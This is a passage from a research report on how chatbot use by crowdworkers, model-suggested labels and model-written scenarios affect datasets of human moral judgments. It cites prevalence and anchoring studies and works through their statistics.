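The high scores undermine the common safeguard of discarding the participants who perform worst. If a check removes the bottom 20% and none of them outsourced an answer, the outsourced share of the remaining sample rises from 9% to about 11%. The inconsistent scale answers matter more for moral ratings. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph may then click through the rating questions carelessly. Those ratings would be closer to noise than to a chatbot's opinion, so researchers could not find their average by running a chatbot on the same items.

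In simulations, Asher and colleagues found that this much undetected outsourcing can reduce observed effects by 10% and increase the number of participants a study needs by up to 30%. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulated case in which an effect of 0.40 standard deviations fell to 0.36 when 10% of submissions were assisted. The formula gives the same result for chatbot answers that don't vary between conditions (0.9 × 0.40). A two-group experiment needs about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40, and about 122 for an effect of 0.36, an increase of just over 20%. The extra spread that unusually high scorers add to the data could account for the rest of the 30%.

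Contamination can also exaggerate a result. Sehgal and colleagues contrast Asher's simulation with Westwood and Frederick's, which projected that 4.4% assistance would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. The assisted answers would have to differ from the rest by about 52 points on average (2.3 / 0.044) to have that effect. Such a large gap is possible on a question where people are split and chatbots all answer the same way. Rilla and colleagues suggest that an experimental effect could be inflated because a model may respond differently to each condition based on patterns it learned in training. In a well-known moral experiment, a chatbot might reproduce the published result even if people no longer would.

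Both simulations assumed a rate more than four times the 1% that Sehgal and colleagues observed across Prolific. At 1%, the effect of 0.40 would fall only to 0.396.

### More uniform and more polite text

Written answers can change in ways that average ratings would not show. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared text generated by language models with free-text answers that three studies had collected before ChatGPT's public release, and which people had therefore certainly written. The model text was more uniform and more positive, particularly when the question was sensitive and asked for a description of a social group. According to Zulkey, people's answers were more concrete and emotional and contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. The models described the same groups in neutral, abstract terms.

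This comparison was between purely human and purely machine text, so it shows the largest effect contamination could have. A worker who asks a chatbot to fix the grammar of a finished answer changes the data less. In the survey that accompanied the simulations, the most common reason people gave for using AI was needing help to express their thoughts. Janet Xu, one of the researchers, is less worried about people who use AI to sharpen an opinion they already have than about people who borrow a chatbot's description of what others think. She did not think use was widespread enough to require corrections or retractions of published studies.

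For moral datasets, the loss would be greatest in the reasons people give and the rules they write. Annotators A, B and C called Dana's action wrong for three different reasons. If all three had asked a chatbot for a reason, they might well have got three versions of the objection to lying. The verdicts and the majority label would have stayed the same, but the dataset would have lost B's appeal to family.

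The change in tone is harder to assess, because whether it matters depends on what the dataset is for. A developer who wants a chatbot to give considerate moral advice may be glad to have fewer contemptuous answers in the training data. But a researcher who wants to know how people judge members of other groups would get a falsely reassuring result, and so would anyone using the dataset to test whether a model can predict those judgments.

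### Contamination without a chatbot

The formulas treat every answer as either human or machine. In Rilla and colleagues' framework of large language model (LLM) pollution, only full delegation, in which a participant hands a whole study to an AI agent, fits that description well. In partial mediation, the participant uses a chatbot for part of the work, such as translating the instructions or suggesting an answer, and the result is a blend. For example, an annotator who would have rated Dana's lie 4 might submit 5 after reading a chatbot's argument for 6.

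In this framework, spillover means changes in people's behaviour when no model takes part. Participants in a game may cooperate less because they suspect that their partner is a bot. People may also carry over habits from earlier chatbot use, and Rilla and colleagues cite evidence that spoken language has changed since ChatGPT appeared. Finally, chatbot use may become so ordinary that participants think it acceptable even where researchers forbid it. In the first two cases, $c$ is zero but $\mu_H$ has changed, and no detector could find the cause in an individual answer. The size of spillover's effect on moral judgments is unknown.

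Lin uses the same three categories and also ranks settings by risk. Text-heavy tasks carry the most risk, browser-based cognitive experiments are an emerging concern, and settings with supervision or identity checks carry less risk.

Both papers also discuss when AI influence should stop counting as contamination and start counting as part of how people normally think. If months of discussing moral problems with a chatbot have changed an annotator's mind, it seems reasonable to record her new views as hers, but not an answer she just copied without considering it. The line between these cases is unclear, but a researcher can at least decide in advance whether the dataset should describe people as they are, including any influence from chatbots, or people thinking unaided.

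### Facts and personal judgments

A chatbot's answer does less harm if the researcher wants the correct answer and doesn't care who supplies it. Velutharambath and colleagues argue that chatbot use may be a lesser concern in factual tasks than in studies meant to capture authentic human judgments. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ask whether the data is meant to represent human behaviour, preferences and opinions and, if so, whether the diversity of the responses matters. They expect the most damage when both answers are yes, as they are for most datasets of moral judgment.

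The argument holds for single answers but is weaker for majority votes. If five people each answer a factual question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is correct about 94% of the time. Suppose three of them copy from the same chatbot, which is right 90% of the time. Those three always form the majority, so the vote is right only 90% of the time, although the chatbot is more accurate than any of the people it replaced. Researchers therefore have reason to care whether their annotators are independent, even in factual work.

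Some questions in a moral dataset are close to factual, such as whether Dana made a promise or whether her brother knew the truth. A chatbot can help with those with little harm to the data. The question of how wrong Dana was has no agreed correct answer, and the researcher is paying for the annotator's own reaction.

### Asking workers not to use chatbots

The best evidence on prevention comes from the same paper, a follow-up to the 2023 MTurk study of summaries. In July 2023 the researchers gave Prolific workers the same task of summarising a medical abstract. They first used a text classifier to estimate chatbot use among 161 workers who received no instructions about it. The estimate was 33% to 35%, depending on how they converted the classifier's scores into a total. As a check, they compared the classifier's labels with records of copying and pasting. It labelled 55% of summaries as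 machine-written where workers had copied and pasted text, and 9% where they had not.

A second experiment randomly divided 720 workers among nine conditions. Some workers received a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring them. Others received an indirect request to write in their own words, or no request. The researchers combined each version with an obstacle (showing the abstract as an image or blocking copy and paste) or with none. The 2023 preprint of the paper gives the classifier's estimate of chatbot use in every condition:

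| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

With about 80 workers in each condition, most of these estimates are uncertain by five or six percentage points either way. The direct request alone and the paste block alone each lowered the rate by less than four points, which could be due to chance. With the conditions pooled, three of the four measures had a statistically significant effect, but the indirect request did not. Combining a direct request with either obstacle cut chatbot use by a little over 40%, but about one summary in six still came from a chatbot.

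With no obstacle in place, the share of workers who admitted using a chatbot fell from 15.8% without a request to 3.0% after a direct request not to use one, while the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The request seems to have discouraged workers from admitting chatbot use more than it discouraged the use itself, even though the researchers had promised that honest answers would not affect payment. Of 31 workers whom the strictest checks had caught, only 11 admitted using a chatbot.

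Prevention also reduced the quality of the summaries. The researchers had marked the key terms in each abstract, which described the participants, the treatment and the outcomes. Summaries that the classifier labelled as machine-written kept 40.1% of these terms, against 31.2% for human ones. The machine-labelled summaries were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% against 27.1% on a measure of shared word sequences. The direct request not to use AI reduced the retention of key terms by 5.8%. The results were similar among summaries that people had apparently written themselves, so lower chatbot use doesn't fully explain the reduction. The researchers suspect that the request made workers reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract. A moral reason has no source text to preserve, so this loss of quality should be smaller for moral data.

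Blocking paste can also make the remaining chatbot use harder to find, because it removes the most useful evidence. Showing text as an image is a weaker obstacle now than it was in July 2023, because ChatGPT gained the ability to read images that September and a worker can now photograph the screen.

Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* cites a different result from this research, a fall from 10.9% to 7.1% after explicit instructions. Those numbers come from a separate measure in the same experiment, which counted only workers who finished impossibly fast or pasted text with traces of ChatGPT's formatting. The researchers designed that measure to avoid false accusations and expected it to miss most chatbot use. By this measure, chatbot use appears less than half as common as the classifier's estimates suggest, and the request appears to reduce it by about a third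 instead of an eighth. Prolific also sensibly advises researchers to explain why they don't want AI use, but the experiment tested a warning about monitoring rather than an explanation.

### What researchers do in practice

In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed chatbot answers in their data. Of these, 41 had expected them and 31 had taken precautions. About two-thirds of those 31 warned workers against using chatbots, 61% used attention checks (questions designed to catch people who aren't reading), and only 32% blocked copying and pasting. But language models pass about 99.8% of attention checks, according to research that Prolific cites.

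Of the 44 researchers who found chatbot answers in their data, 57% excluded them, 27% kept them with a label, and 14% (six researchers) kept them without any special treatment. Anyone who later downloads the datasets from those six will have no way of knowing that they contain chatbot answers.

Combining several measures may work better than relying on one. After the pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste, the same laboratory added two human-verification tests, a hidden instruction that only software would read, and a block on pasting. In the main study, only 4.7% tried to copy or paste, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025). There was no control group, so the measures may not account for the whole drop. The checks also gave inconsistent results. Sixteen participants followed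 the hidden instruction, but only two of them had a suspicious score on the verification test that ran in the background. A few others passed every check but submitted identical nonsense.

Live video sessions, in which participants answer aloud, offer the strongest verification, but they take far more staff time. They also remove anonymity, which could make people less candid about moral questions. They may still be worthwhile for a small reference set.

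### Platform checks and the gap for ratings

As of late 2026, Prolific offers researchers two automatic checks. Bot checks look for AI agents by examining mouse movements, pacing and other signals on any type of question. LLM checks look for people using chatbots, but only on free-text questions, by tracking pasting and tab switching. Prolific reports 98.7% precision for the LLM checks in its own tests, but precision doesn't measure how many cases they missed. Lin notes that nobody has independently validated the platforms' countermeasures against people trying to evade them.

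Prolific also gives researchers credit worth twice the cost of any submission that its bot checks rate as "low authenticity", under the terms in *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*. The study must run on one of four supported survey tools with the checks switched on, and researchers in Italy, Spain and Brazil are excluded. Prolific doesn't accept other evidence, so researchers receive nothing for an agent that the checks miss. The guarantee also doesn't cover submissions from people who ask a chatbot for the answers.

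This leaves moral ratings almost unprotected. An annotator who asks a chatbot how wrong Dana's lie was and then clicks "6" is a real person, so she should pass the bot checks, and the LLM checks don't apply to a rating scale. The gap is sizable, since Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of all assisted submissions contained choices, ratings or exact answers.

Prolific's advice on study design is little help in collecting moral judgments. It recommends asking about personal experience, as in "the last time you opened a social media app", and tying questions to material in the study. But a dataset of moral judgments needs many people to judge the same story, which rules out questions about each person's own life. Tying the question to the story doesn't help much, because a worker can copy or photograph both. Clear instructions are probably more useful, since some participants told Zhang,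 Xu and Alvero that they used AI when the instructions confused them.

Sehgal and colleagues recommend extending the checks to ratings and choices, and vetting workers by combining signals of poor quality across many studies. Vetting across studies makes sense because a few workers account for most of the assistance. The platforms would have to do it, since a researcher who collects 50 ratings from one worker sees too little to recognise a habit. Payment records won't reveal the habit either, because researchers approve assisted submissions as readily as any others.

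## How labels suggested by a model shift human annotators

Researchers sometimes deliberately show annotators a model's suggested label with every item, a workflow called pre-annotation. The labels in the finished dataset can be described as human because a person approved each one, but how accurate that description is depends on anchoring, the pull of a first suggested answer on a person's own judgment.

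### Why the model goes first

Labelling by hand is slow because an annotator may have to check thousands of texts against dozens of categories. Confirming a label suggested by a model looks like less work than choosing one. According to *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), this approach, called pre-annotation, can cost less than manual labelling and be more accurate than a model working alone. It also seems to leave people in charge, since annotators can reject any suggestion.

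If the screen shows "not wrong" beside Dana's story, an annotator who hasn't made up her mind may start from that answer and look for reasons to support it, such as the lie sparing the brother's feelings. Another may lean towards "wrong", but not strongly enough to bother disagreeing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the pull of a starting answer, called anchoring, in 1974. It is especially strong when the suggested answer is plausible, as either answer is on a contested moral question.

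Beck and colleagues borrow their explanation from survey research, where one person often checks codes that another has assigned. Reviewers try to save effort, rely on mental shortcuts, defer to sources they like, and expect a system's answers to follow some logic. These habits lead to undercorrection, or accepting a wrong suggestion. Reviewers can also overcorrect by changing a right one. Both terms apply only if an item has a right answer, and an item like Dana's may not.

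### An experiment with 410 annotators

The most direct measurement comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), which collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 annotators recruited on Prolific. The annotators identified themes in community conversations and made no moral judgments. The main set of conversations came from New York and dealt with Covid-19 resources and vaccination, and a second set came from Boston before its 2021 mayoral election. The researchers took 200 excerpts from each set. For New York, annotators chose from 20 labels, such as mistrust of the vaccine or the influence of family and friends on a health decision. Several labels could apply to one excerpt.

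Five annotators labelled each excerpt in each condition. A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list headed "Suggested tags", as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as options already highlighted on the screen. The researchers repeated the plain-list condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and again with the Boston conversations.

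The suggestions didn't save annotators time, although that is the motivation for the workflow. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a New York excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. Part of the difference may be because the assisted groups were also asked to rate the suggestions.

In most comparisons, annotators who saw suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task and the community. The researchers found no evidence that their understanding had changed, since about 12% of answers to the check questions were wrong, with no significant difference between conditions. But the check questions used excerpts on which nearly everyone agreed, so they could detect inattention and would have missed a shift in how annotators judged ambiguous excerpts.

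When annotators worked without suggestions, 40% of the labels GPT-4 proposed matched labels chosen by at least three of the five. When they could see GPT-4's proposals, that overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI therefore did little to prevent the shift. With Llama's suggestions, the overlap was 65%.

GPT-4's suggestions changed what an analyst would learn from the conversations. In the control group, a majority of annotators found people basing vaccine decisions on data in only 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of the three personal motivations on the list. Among annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions, the count was 19, and it tied for second place.

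GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels had not changed. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the reference labels came from annotators who had seen Llama's suggestions. The increase varied by label. GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82 on trust in community organisations, but stayed at 0.81 on hopes for life after the pandemic because people and the model had largely agreed from the start. Annotators didn't accept every suggestion, and the score reached only 0.40 on the label for remarks about the conversation itself.

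The two models' labels resembled each other more than either set resembled the unassisted crowd's. Llama scored 0.62 when the researchers treated GPT-4's labels as correct. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a model's labels may reflect a different concept of a theme than people have, and that annotators who accept its suggestions adopt that concept. They caution that specialists, or people with ties to the community, might be harder to sway than crowdworkers.

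### Why a majority vote doesn't cancel the effect

A shared suggestion pulls all five annotators in the same direction, as copying from the same chatbot does, so a majority vote does little to protect against it. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research with the same implication, which found that errors are fairly random when people label by hand but follow more of a pattern in pre-annotated data.

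A vote can even amplify the pull. Suppose each annotator, working alone, would agree with the model 40% of the time. When they see its suggestion, those who would have disagreed adopt it half the time. Individual agreement rises to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70. If $p$ is the individual rate, the chance that at least three of five annotators agree with the model is

$$P = 10\,p^3(1-p)^2 + 5\,p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

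This gives majority agreement of about 32% without suggestions and 84% with them, a rise of 52 percentage points, compared with 30 for each individual. Taking the majority also amplifies a weaker influence. If annotators gave up their own answer only one time in ten, individual agreement would rise from 40% to 46%, and majority agreement from 32% to 43%.

The formula assumes that the five annotators decide independently and that the chance of agreement is the same for every item. The table compares the formula's results with those from New York. The 40% in the calculation is one annotator's rate, while the 40% that Schroeder and colleagues observed is the rate for a majority.

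| Annotators who must agree | Observed, no suggestions | Observed, GPT-4's suggestions shown | Calculated, no suggestions | Calculated, suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 32% | 84% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 9% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 1% | 17% |

The calculation comes close for a simple majority but underestimates how often all five annotators agree. One would expect this if some excerpts are clear and others ambiguous, because all five tend to agree with the model on a clear excerpt.

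Independence could also fail in a way that weakens the amplification. For example, half the suggestions might convince every annotator and the other half might convince none. Individual agreement would still be 70%, but majority agreement would rise to 66% instead of 84%, which is still more than double its starting level.

Suppose the screen had suggested "not wrong" for Dana's item, and annotators A, B and C, who answered "wrong", each had an even chance of adopting the suggestion. The label would have stayed "wrong" only if all three had kept their answers, a one-in-eight chance.

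A suggestion of "wrong" would not have changed the label, but it would have made the vote look more decisive. If D and E each had an even chance of switching, there would be a 75% chance that at least one of them did. The vote would then be at least four to one, enough to meet the threshold typically used for keeping scenarios in ETHICS. An item that people disagree about could therefore enter a dataset as a clear case.

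### Advice on moral dilemmas

Most of the evidence on moral judgment comes from experiments in which people read a chatbot's advice before answering. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answer was sometimes yes and sometimes no. The researchers then showed participants one of these answers with a version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the "bridge" version, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger into the trolley's path.

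The advice shifted participants' judgments in both versions. In the bridge version, 63% of those who read ChatGPT's advice to push said that pushing was right, compared with 25% of those who read its advice not to. Attributing the same text to a human moral advisor made no significant difference. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Asking annotators whether a suggestion influenced them is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

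Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who had ignored the advice were presumably less likely to remember these details, so the average effect across all recruits was probably smaller than the one they reported.

The same researchers' next experiment is closer to pre-annotation, because some participants saw only a verdict. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave 1,269 people the bridge problem. When ChatGPT's advice came with an argument, 70% of those advised to push and 27% of those advised not to push thought pushing was right. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. Including an argument made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice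 that gets them out of it.

They also note that ChatGPT no longer takes sides on the trolley problem. This does little to protect annotators in pre-annotation, where the researcher asks the model for a label and shows them whatever it produces.

Neither experiment had a group without advice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) compared 1,814 Japanese participants, divided among four decision tasks, with 111 people who had answered the same kinds of question unaided a few weeks earlier. Advice from ChatGPT or a supposed expert shifted answers to the switch problem but had no significant effect on the bridge problem. Each condition had over 100 people, so a shift as large as the one in the earlier experiments would very probably have shown up. Ikeda suggests that pushing someone arouses negative emotions strong enough to make people resist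 advice. The difference in samples may also matter, since Ikeda's included people who might not have remembered the advice.

By contrast, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) report in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* that AI advice with reasons influenced people about as much as a human majority did, and that advice without reasons influenced them less. They assigned 165 people in Russia to four groups and gave them 18 dilemmas. One group answered without any influence. A second heard answers from what they believed was an AI system, although a researcher was playing recordings in a robotic voice. A third heard the same kind of answers with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. The fourth joined a video call in which six actors all gave the same scripted answer. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what most people would say.

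The result depends on a conformity index that Venerina and colleagues define in two incompatible ways. They first define it as the share of answers that matched the scripted ones. In the analysis, it is the average distance from "predicted" answers, with a lower number meaning more conformity. The averages were 1.56 for AI alone, 1.23 for AI with reasons and 1.12 for the human majority, which are too high to be shares. But the authors say the predicted answers came from the control group, which heard no advice. Taken literally, this means that a lower score would show less conformity, and AI advice without reasons would have had the largest effect.

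They may have meant the distance from the scripted answers, in which case their interpretation holds. Even then, they don't report the control group's score on this index, so the result ranks the three sources of influence without showing how much any of them changed people's answers. The experiment by Krügel and colleagues is more reliable on whether reasons matter, because it is larger and reports simple percentages.

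Participants in the Russian study answered aloud and then filled in a private form, which allows a comparison that doesn't depend on the index. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group given AI answers with reasons and 0.8% in the group given AI answers without them. People went along with other people in public while privately disagreeing. Annotators usually work alone, so that kind of conformity should be rare in pre-annotation. An annotator who changes her answer is more likely to have accepted the suggestion or to want to save effort.

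A suggestion may also affect later items. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to change their ratings. On a nine-point scale of immorality, the ratings that the chatbot tried to raise went from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and were at 4.7 two weeks later. The ratings that it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and were at 7.0 after two weeks.

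The chatbot always pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, but extreme ratings also tend to move this way when people answer the same question again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. A persuasive conversation is a much stronger influence than a label on a screen. But if some of the effect of suggestions lasts, annotators who have spent a day reviewing a model's verdicts will still be influenced by them when they later judge without assistance.

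### Who notices a wrong suggestion

Moral dilemmas make it hard to say whether following a suggestion was a mistake. Beck and colleagues avoided this problem by using a task with correct answers. They asked 2,784 people on Prolific to each check ten greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors, and they scored answers on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

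Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. About 1,200 of the participants had reported theirs a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Sceptics caught more errors than people with more favourable views of AI and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed like those with favourable views, which suggests that an ordinary crowd of annotators may be fairly trusting. The finding is a correlation, so making someone more sceptical might not make them more accurate. Still, the choice of reviewers can affect the labels even when the answers are objective.

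The effort required also affected the results. Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and they marked fewer figures as wrong than the other half did. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. Participants whose first three suggestions were all wrong were no more cautious afterwards than those whose first three were all right.

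The kind of error most affected whether participants caught it. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Errors in moral labels are closer to the last kind, because an annotator can't find a questionable verdict on Dana by comparing it with a table.

The experiment shows which reviewers are likely to miss a wrong suggestion, and under what conditions. It had no group without suggestions, so it can't measure how many errors reviewers would have made on their own.

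### The closest test on moral material

No experiment appears to have randomly varied whether people saw suggested labels while giving moral verdicts. In the nearest study, *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?*, Islam and Goldwasser (2025) asked nine annotators to review GPT-4o's labels for 150 tweets about Covid-19 vaccines. Each label named the moral value that a tweet appealed to, such as care, fairness or liberty, and who was helping or harming whom. The annotators were identifying moral appeals in other people's words rather than judging whether an action was wrong.

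The annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure related to kappa) of 0.979. Measured against the labels they accepted or corrected, GPT-4o's accuracy was 90.8%. All nine said the labels and explanations made the task easier.

These figures can't show whether GPT-4o labelled the tweets well or its suggestions swayed the annotators. The annotators saw GPT-4o's answer before giving the labels it was scored against, and nobody labelled the tweets unaided. Since everyone saw the same suggestion, anchoring would have increased their agreement with one another as well as with the model. Accepting a suggestion also took one click, whereas rejecting it meant choosing another moral value and highlighting the people involved. This kind of imbalance reduced corrections in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

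Without explanations, the model's measured accuracy fell to 64.8%. The explanations may have helped annotators see that GPT-4o was right, but they may also have made doubtful labels more convincing. One tweet only reported that the Pentagon would require vaccination for all troops. GPT-4o labelled it as an appeal to authority and explained that the Pentagon was protecting the troops' health, a motive the tweet didn't mention. Islam and Goldwasser give this as an example of bias in the explanations and conclude that human oversight remains essential.

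### Correction or anchoring?

A defender of pre-annotation could reply that the unassisted labels are the faulty ones. Someone choosing from 20 themes for a dollar or two will overlook some, and may look again after seeing a suggestion. On this view, annotators in New York's assisted groups agreed with GPT-4 because its suggestions were correct.

In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say in several languages, an expert re-examined a set of examples chosen largely because their labels disagreed. The original annotators had rarely assigned a wrong label, but for most categories they had missed many correct ones, often about half. A model had caught some of the missed labels, including one for an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian". These omissions were real, but the way the examples were chosen makes the original annotators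 look less accurate than they were overall.

One way to tell whether a model's suggestions correct annotators or anchor them is to compare the labels with a reference independent of the model. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, did this with 51 high-school students who looked for signs of osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Measured against the labels in a public database, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI assistance. But the AI had learned from labels in the same database, so a mistake that a student copied from it could count as correct. Measured against the judgment of three independent radiology readers, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

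The second comparison shows that the measured benefit of a suggestion can depend on where the reference labels came from, but it is not decisive. The readers often disagreed with one another, and they considered 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to classify, which left 27.

No panel can supply the right answer to a contested moral item, but researchers could compare ordinary annotators with careful ones who work unaided and have more time and better pay. If a model's suggestions bring the ordinary annotators closer to the careful group, it is plausible that the suggestions are correcting errors. If the ordinary annotators instead move towards the model and away from the careful group, that would suggest anchoring.

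A stronger test is to give different people different suggestions. Suppose 60% of people would call Dana's lie wrong without help. A researcher shows "wrong" to one random group and "not wrong" to another, and 75% of the first group and 45% of the second then call it wrong. Both groups read the same story, so the suggestion must have caused the 30-point gap. If suggestions only made people read more carefully, both groups should have moved in the same direction. Krügel and colleagues' experiments had this design, and opposite advice moved people's judgments in opposite directions, so the shifts can't all have been corrections.

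It also helps to ask annotators about the facts of the story separately, because a suggestion may change a verdict only by reminding an annotator of a fact she overlooked, such as Dana's promise. If she already knew about the promise and changes her verdict anyway, the suggestion has altered her moral judgment.

### What might reduce the pull

The simplest remedy is to collect a judgment before showing the suggestion. *WhoSaidIt* did this to avoid anchoring. Baltay and colleagues also recorded each student's first diagnosis and confidence before revealing the AI's answer. Neither study compared this order with the usual one, so neither shows how much it reduces anchoring in the final answer. Its main advantage is that it preserves an answer given before the annotator saw the suggestion. Researchers building a moral dataset could store both answers and use the change between them to measure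 the suggestion's influence.

Having annotators judge before they see the model's suggestions removes most of the hoped-for time saving, because they still have to do the whole task. This matters less if suggestions don't save time anyway, as Schroeder and colleagues found.

They propose, but didn't test, showing several alternatives or the model's confidence instead of a single set of suggestions. Alternatives make sense for a long list of themes, where they could remind annotators of options without favouring one. For a verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong", showing both alternatives amounts to making no suggestion. The researcher could add an argument for each side, but the model would then influence which considerations people think about.

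Beck and colleagues recommend having one group of annotators decide whether a suggested label is wrong and another group correct it. That way, nobody has a reason to accept a label just to avoid the work of correcting it. They also advise recruiting annotators with varied attitudes to AI, which researchers would have to measure first.

An unassisted control sample can reveal anchoring, though it doesn't prevent it. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech in combinations of text and images, the researchers worried that a model's hints had influenced their annotators, so they had the same annotators label 500 new examples without hints. Agreement between annotators was almost the same without hints (kappa of 0.57) as with them (0.59), and the researchers concluded that the hints had a negligible effect.

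This is mildly reassuring, since hints that strongly pushed annotators toward the same labels should have made them agree more. But agreement is the wrong measure, because hints could change which labels annotators chose without changing how often they disagreed. The annotators had also worked with hints before, so the model's earlier suggestions may have influenced their labels on the control sample.

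A better check would use new annotators and divide the items at random. The model would label all the items, but only half of the annotators would see its labels. The researcher would compare how often each half agreed with the model. With 500 items in each half, this would reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points in the majority labels, but could easily miss one of three or four. A shift as large as the one in New York would be obvious with a few dozen items in each half.

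## Moral scenarios written by models

A suggested label influences how people judge a story. A model that writes the story can also determine which actions are available and which values are said to be at stake. Researchers began building moral datasets from model-written stories soon after GPT-4 was released in March 2023, and most later designs follow similar steps.

### From a seed to a dilemma

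A model asked for moral dilemmas without further guidance may write the same story many times with the names changed, so researchers usually start each dilemma from a different seed, such as an action, a topic or a value. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) describes the whole process and follows one dilemma through it.

1. Seed. They took everyday actions from Social Chemistry 101, choosing ones on which its annotators expected some disagreement. One was eating a food you don't like.
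2. Draft. GPT-4 turned the action into three sentences: a background, a complication, and a question with two possible answers. You are a guest at a friend's house and dislike the dish. Your friend worked hard on it. Do you force yourself to eat it or admit that you don't like it?
3. Consequences. For each action, GPT-4 wrote a short story about what might go wrong. If you eat, you get food poisoning and your friend feels guilty. If you refuse, your friend is hurt and embarrassed.
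4. People and values. GPT-4 listed everyone affected, the values involved for each of them, and a reason for each value. Honesty counted in favour of refusing, and respect for your friend's effort in favour of eating.
5. Automatic filter. From more than 50,000 dilemmas, the researchers removed values that appeared in fewer than 100, sorted the rest into 17 topics and drew 80 dilemmas from each, which left 1,360.
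6. Human check. They compared some of the dilemmas with posts on Reddit.

Each step builds on the one before, so an odd detail invented in one step can affect later ones. The list of people affected in the dinner scenario includes a health care provider, whose value is professionalism, only because GPT-4 had made up the food poisoning.

The drafts can also differ greatly from their seeds. "Staying at a stable job" became a story about an employee who discovers a drug company is hiding harmful side effects. A seed about calling ahead for a restaurant reservation became a question about whether to lie about an anniversary to get a better table. When Chiu and colleagues mapped the values onto Aristotle's virtues, truthfulness accounted for more than half. They suggest this may reflect developers' efforts to make models honest. The format may also contribute, since telling or hiding the truth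 is an easy way to give a story two opposed actions.

The filter also makes the dataset less like ordinary life by removing rare values, and with them unusual considerations. It also draws 80 dilemmas from every topic, so religion gets as many as the workplace, regardless of how often people face dilemmas in each.

### Thirty posts from Reddit

For the human check, Chiu and colleagues took 30 posts from a forum that collects the most controversial cases from r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum that also supplied the anecdotes in Scruples. Software found the three most similar dilemmas for each post, and the researchers judged whether they were similar. A dilemma had to meet only one of four criteria to count as similar, such as covering one of the post's conflicts or telling a similar story from another person's side. For a post by a father of two whose wife wanted him to give up Dungeons &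 Dragons, both raters accepted a dilemma about a gamer whose new partner dislikes video games.

The researchers report that half of the dilemmas were similar. Their agreement statistics (an F1 of 0.857 and a kappa of 0.526) are exactly what would result if both raters found a match for 18 of the 30 posts, neither found one for six, and they disagreed about the other six.

This shows that the dataset has counterparts to a good share of real conflicts, but it is much weaker evidence about the typical dilemma in the dataset. The test used at most 90 of the 1,360 dilemmas, under 7%, and the software had picked those for their resemblance to a real post. Starting from a random sample of the dilemmas and looking for real counterparts would have been a harder test.

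The researchers also checked the values GPT-4 had listed. They chose five posts whose dilemmas matched closely and searched the top-level comments for those values, counting synonyms and related words. They found about 60% of the values. This figure rests on five favourable cases and has no baseline. Words related to "respect" or "trust" probably occur in the comments on most family quarrels, so some of the values would have matched comments on unrelated posts too.

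### What people accepted in ValuePrism

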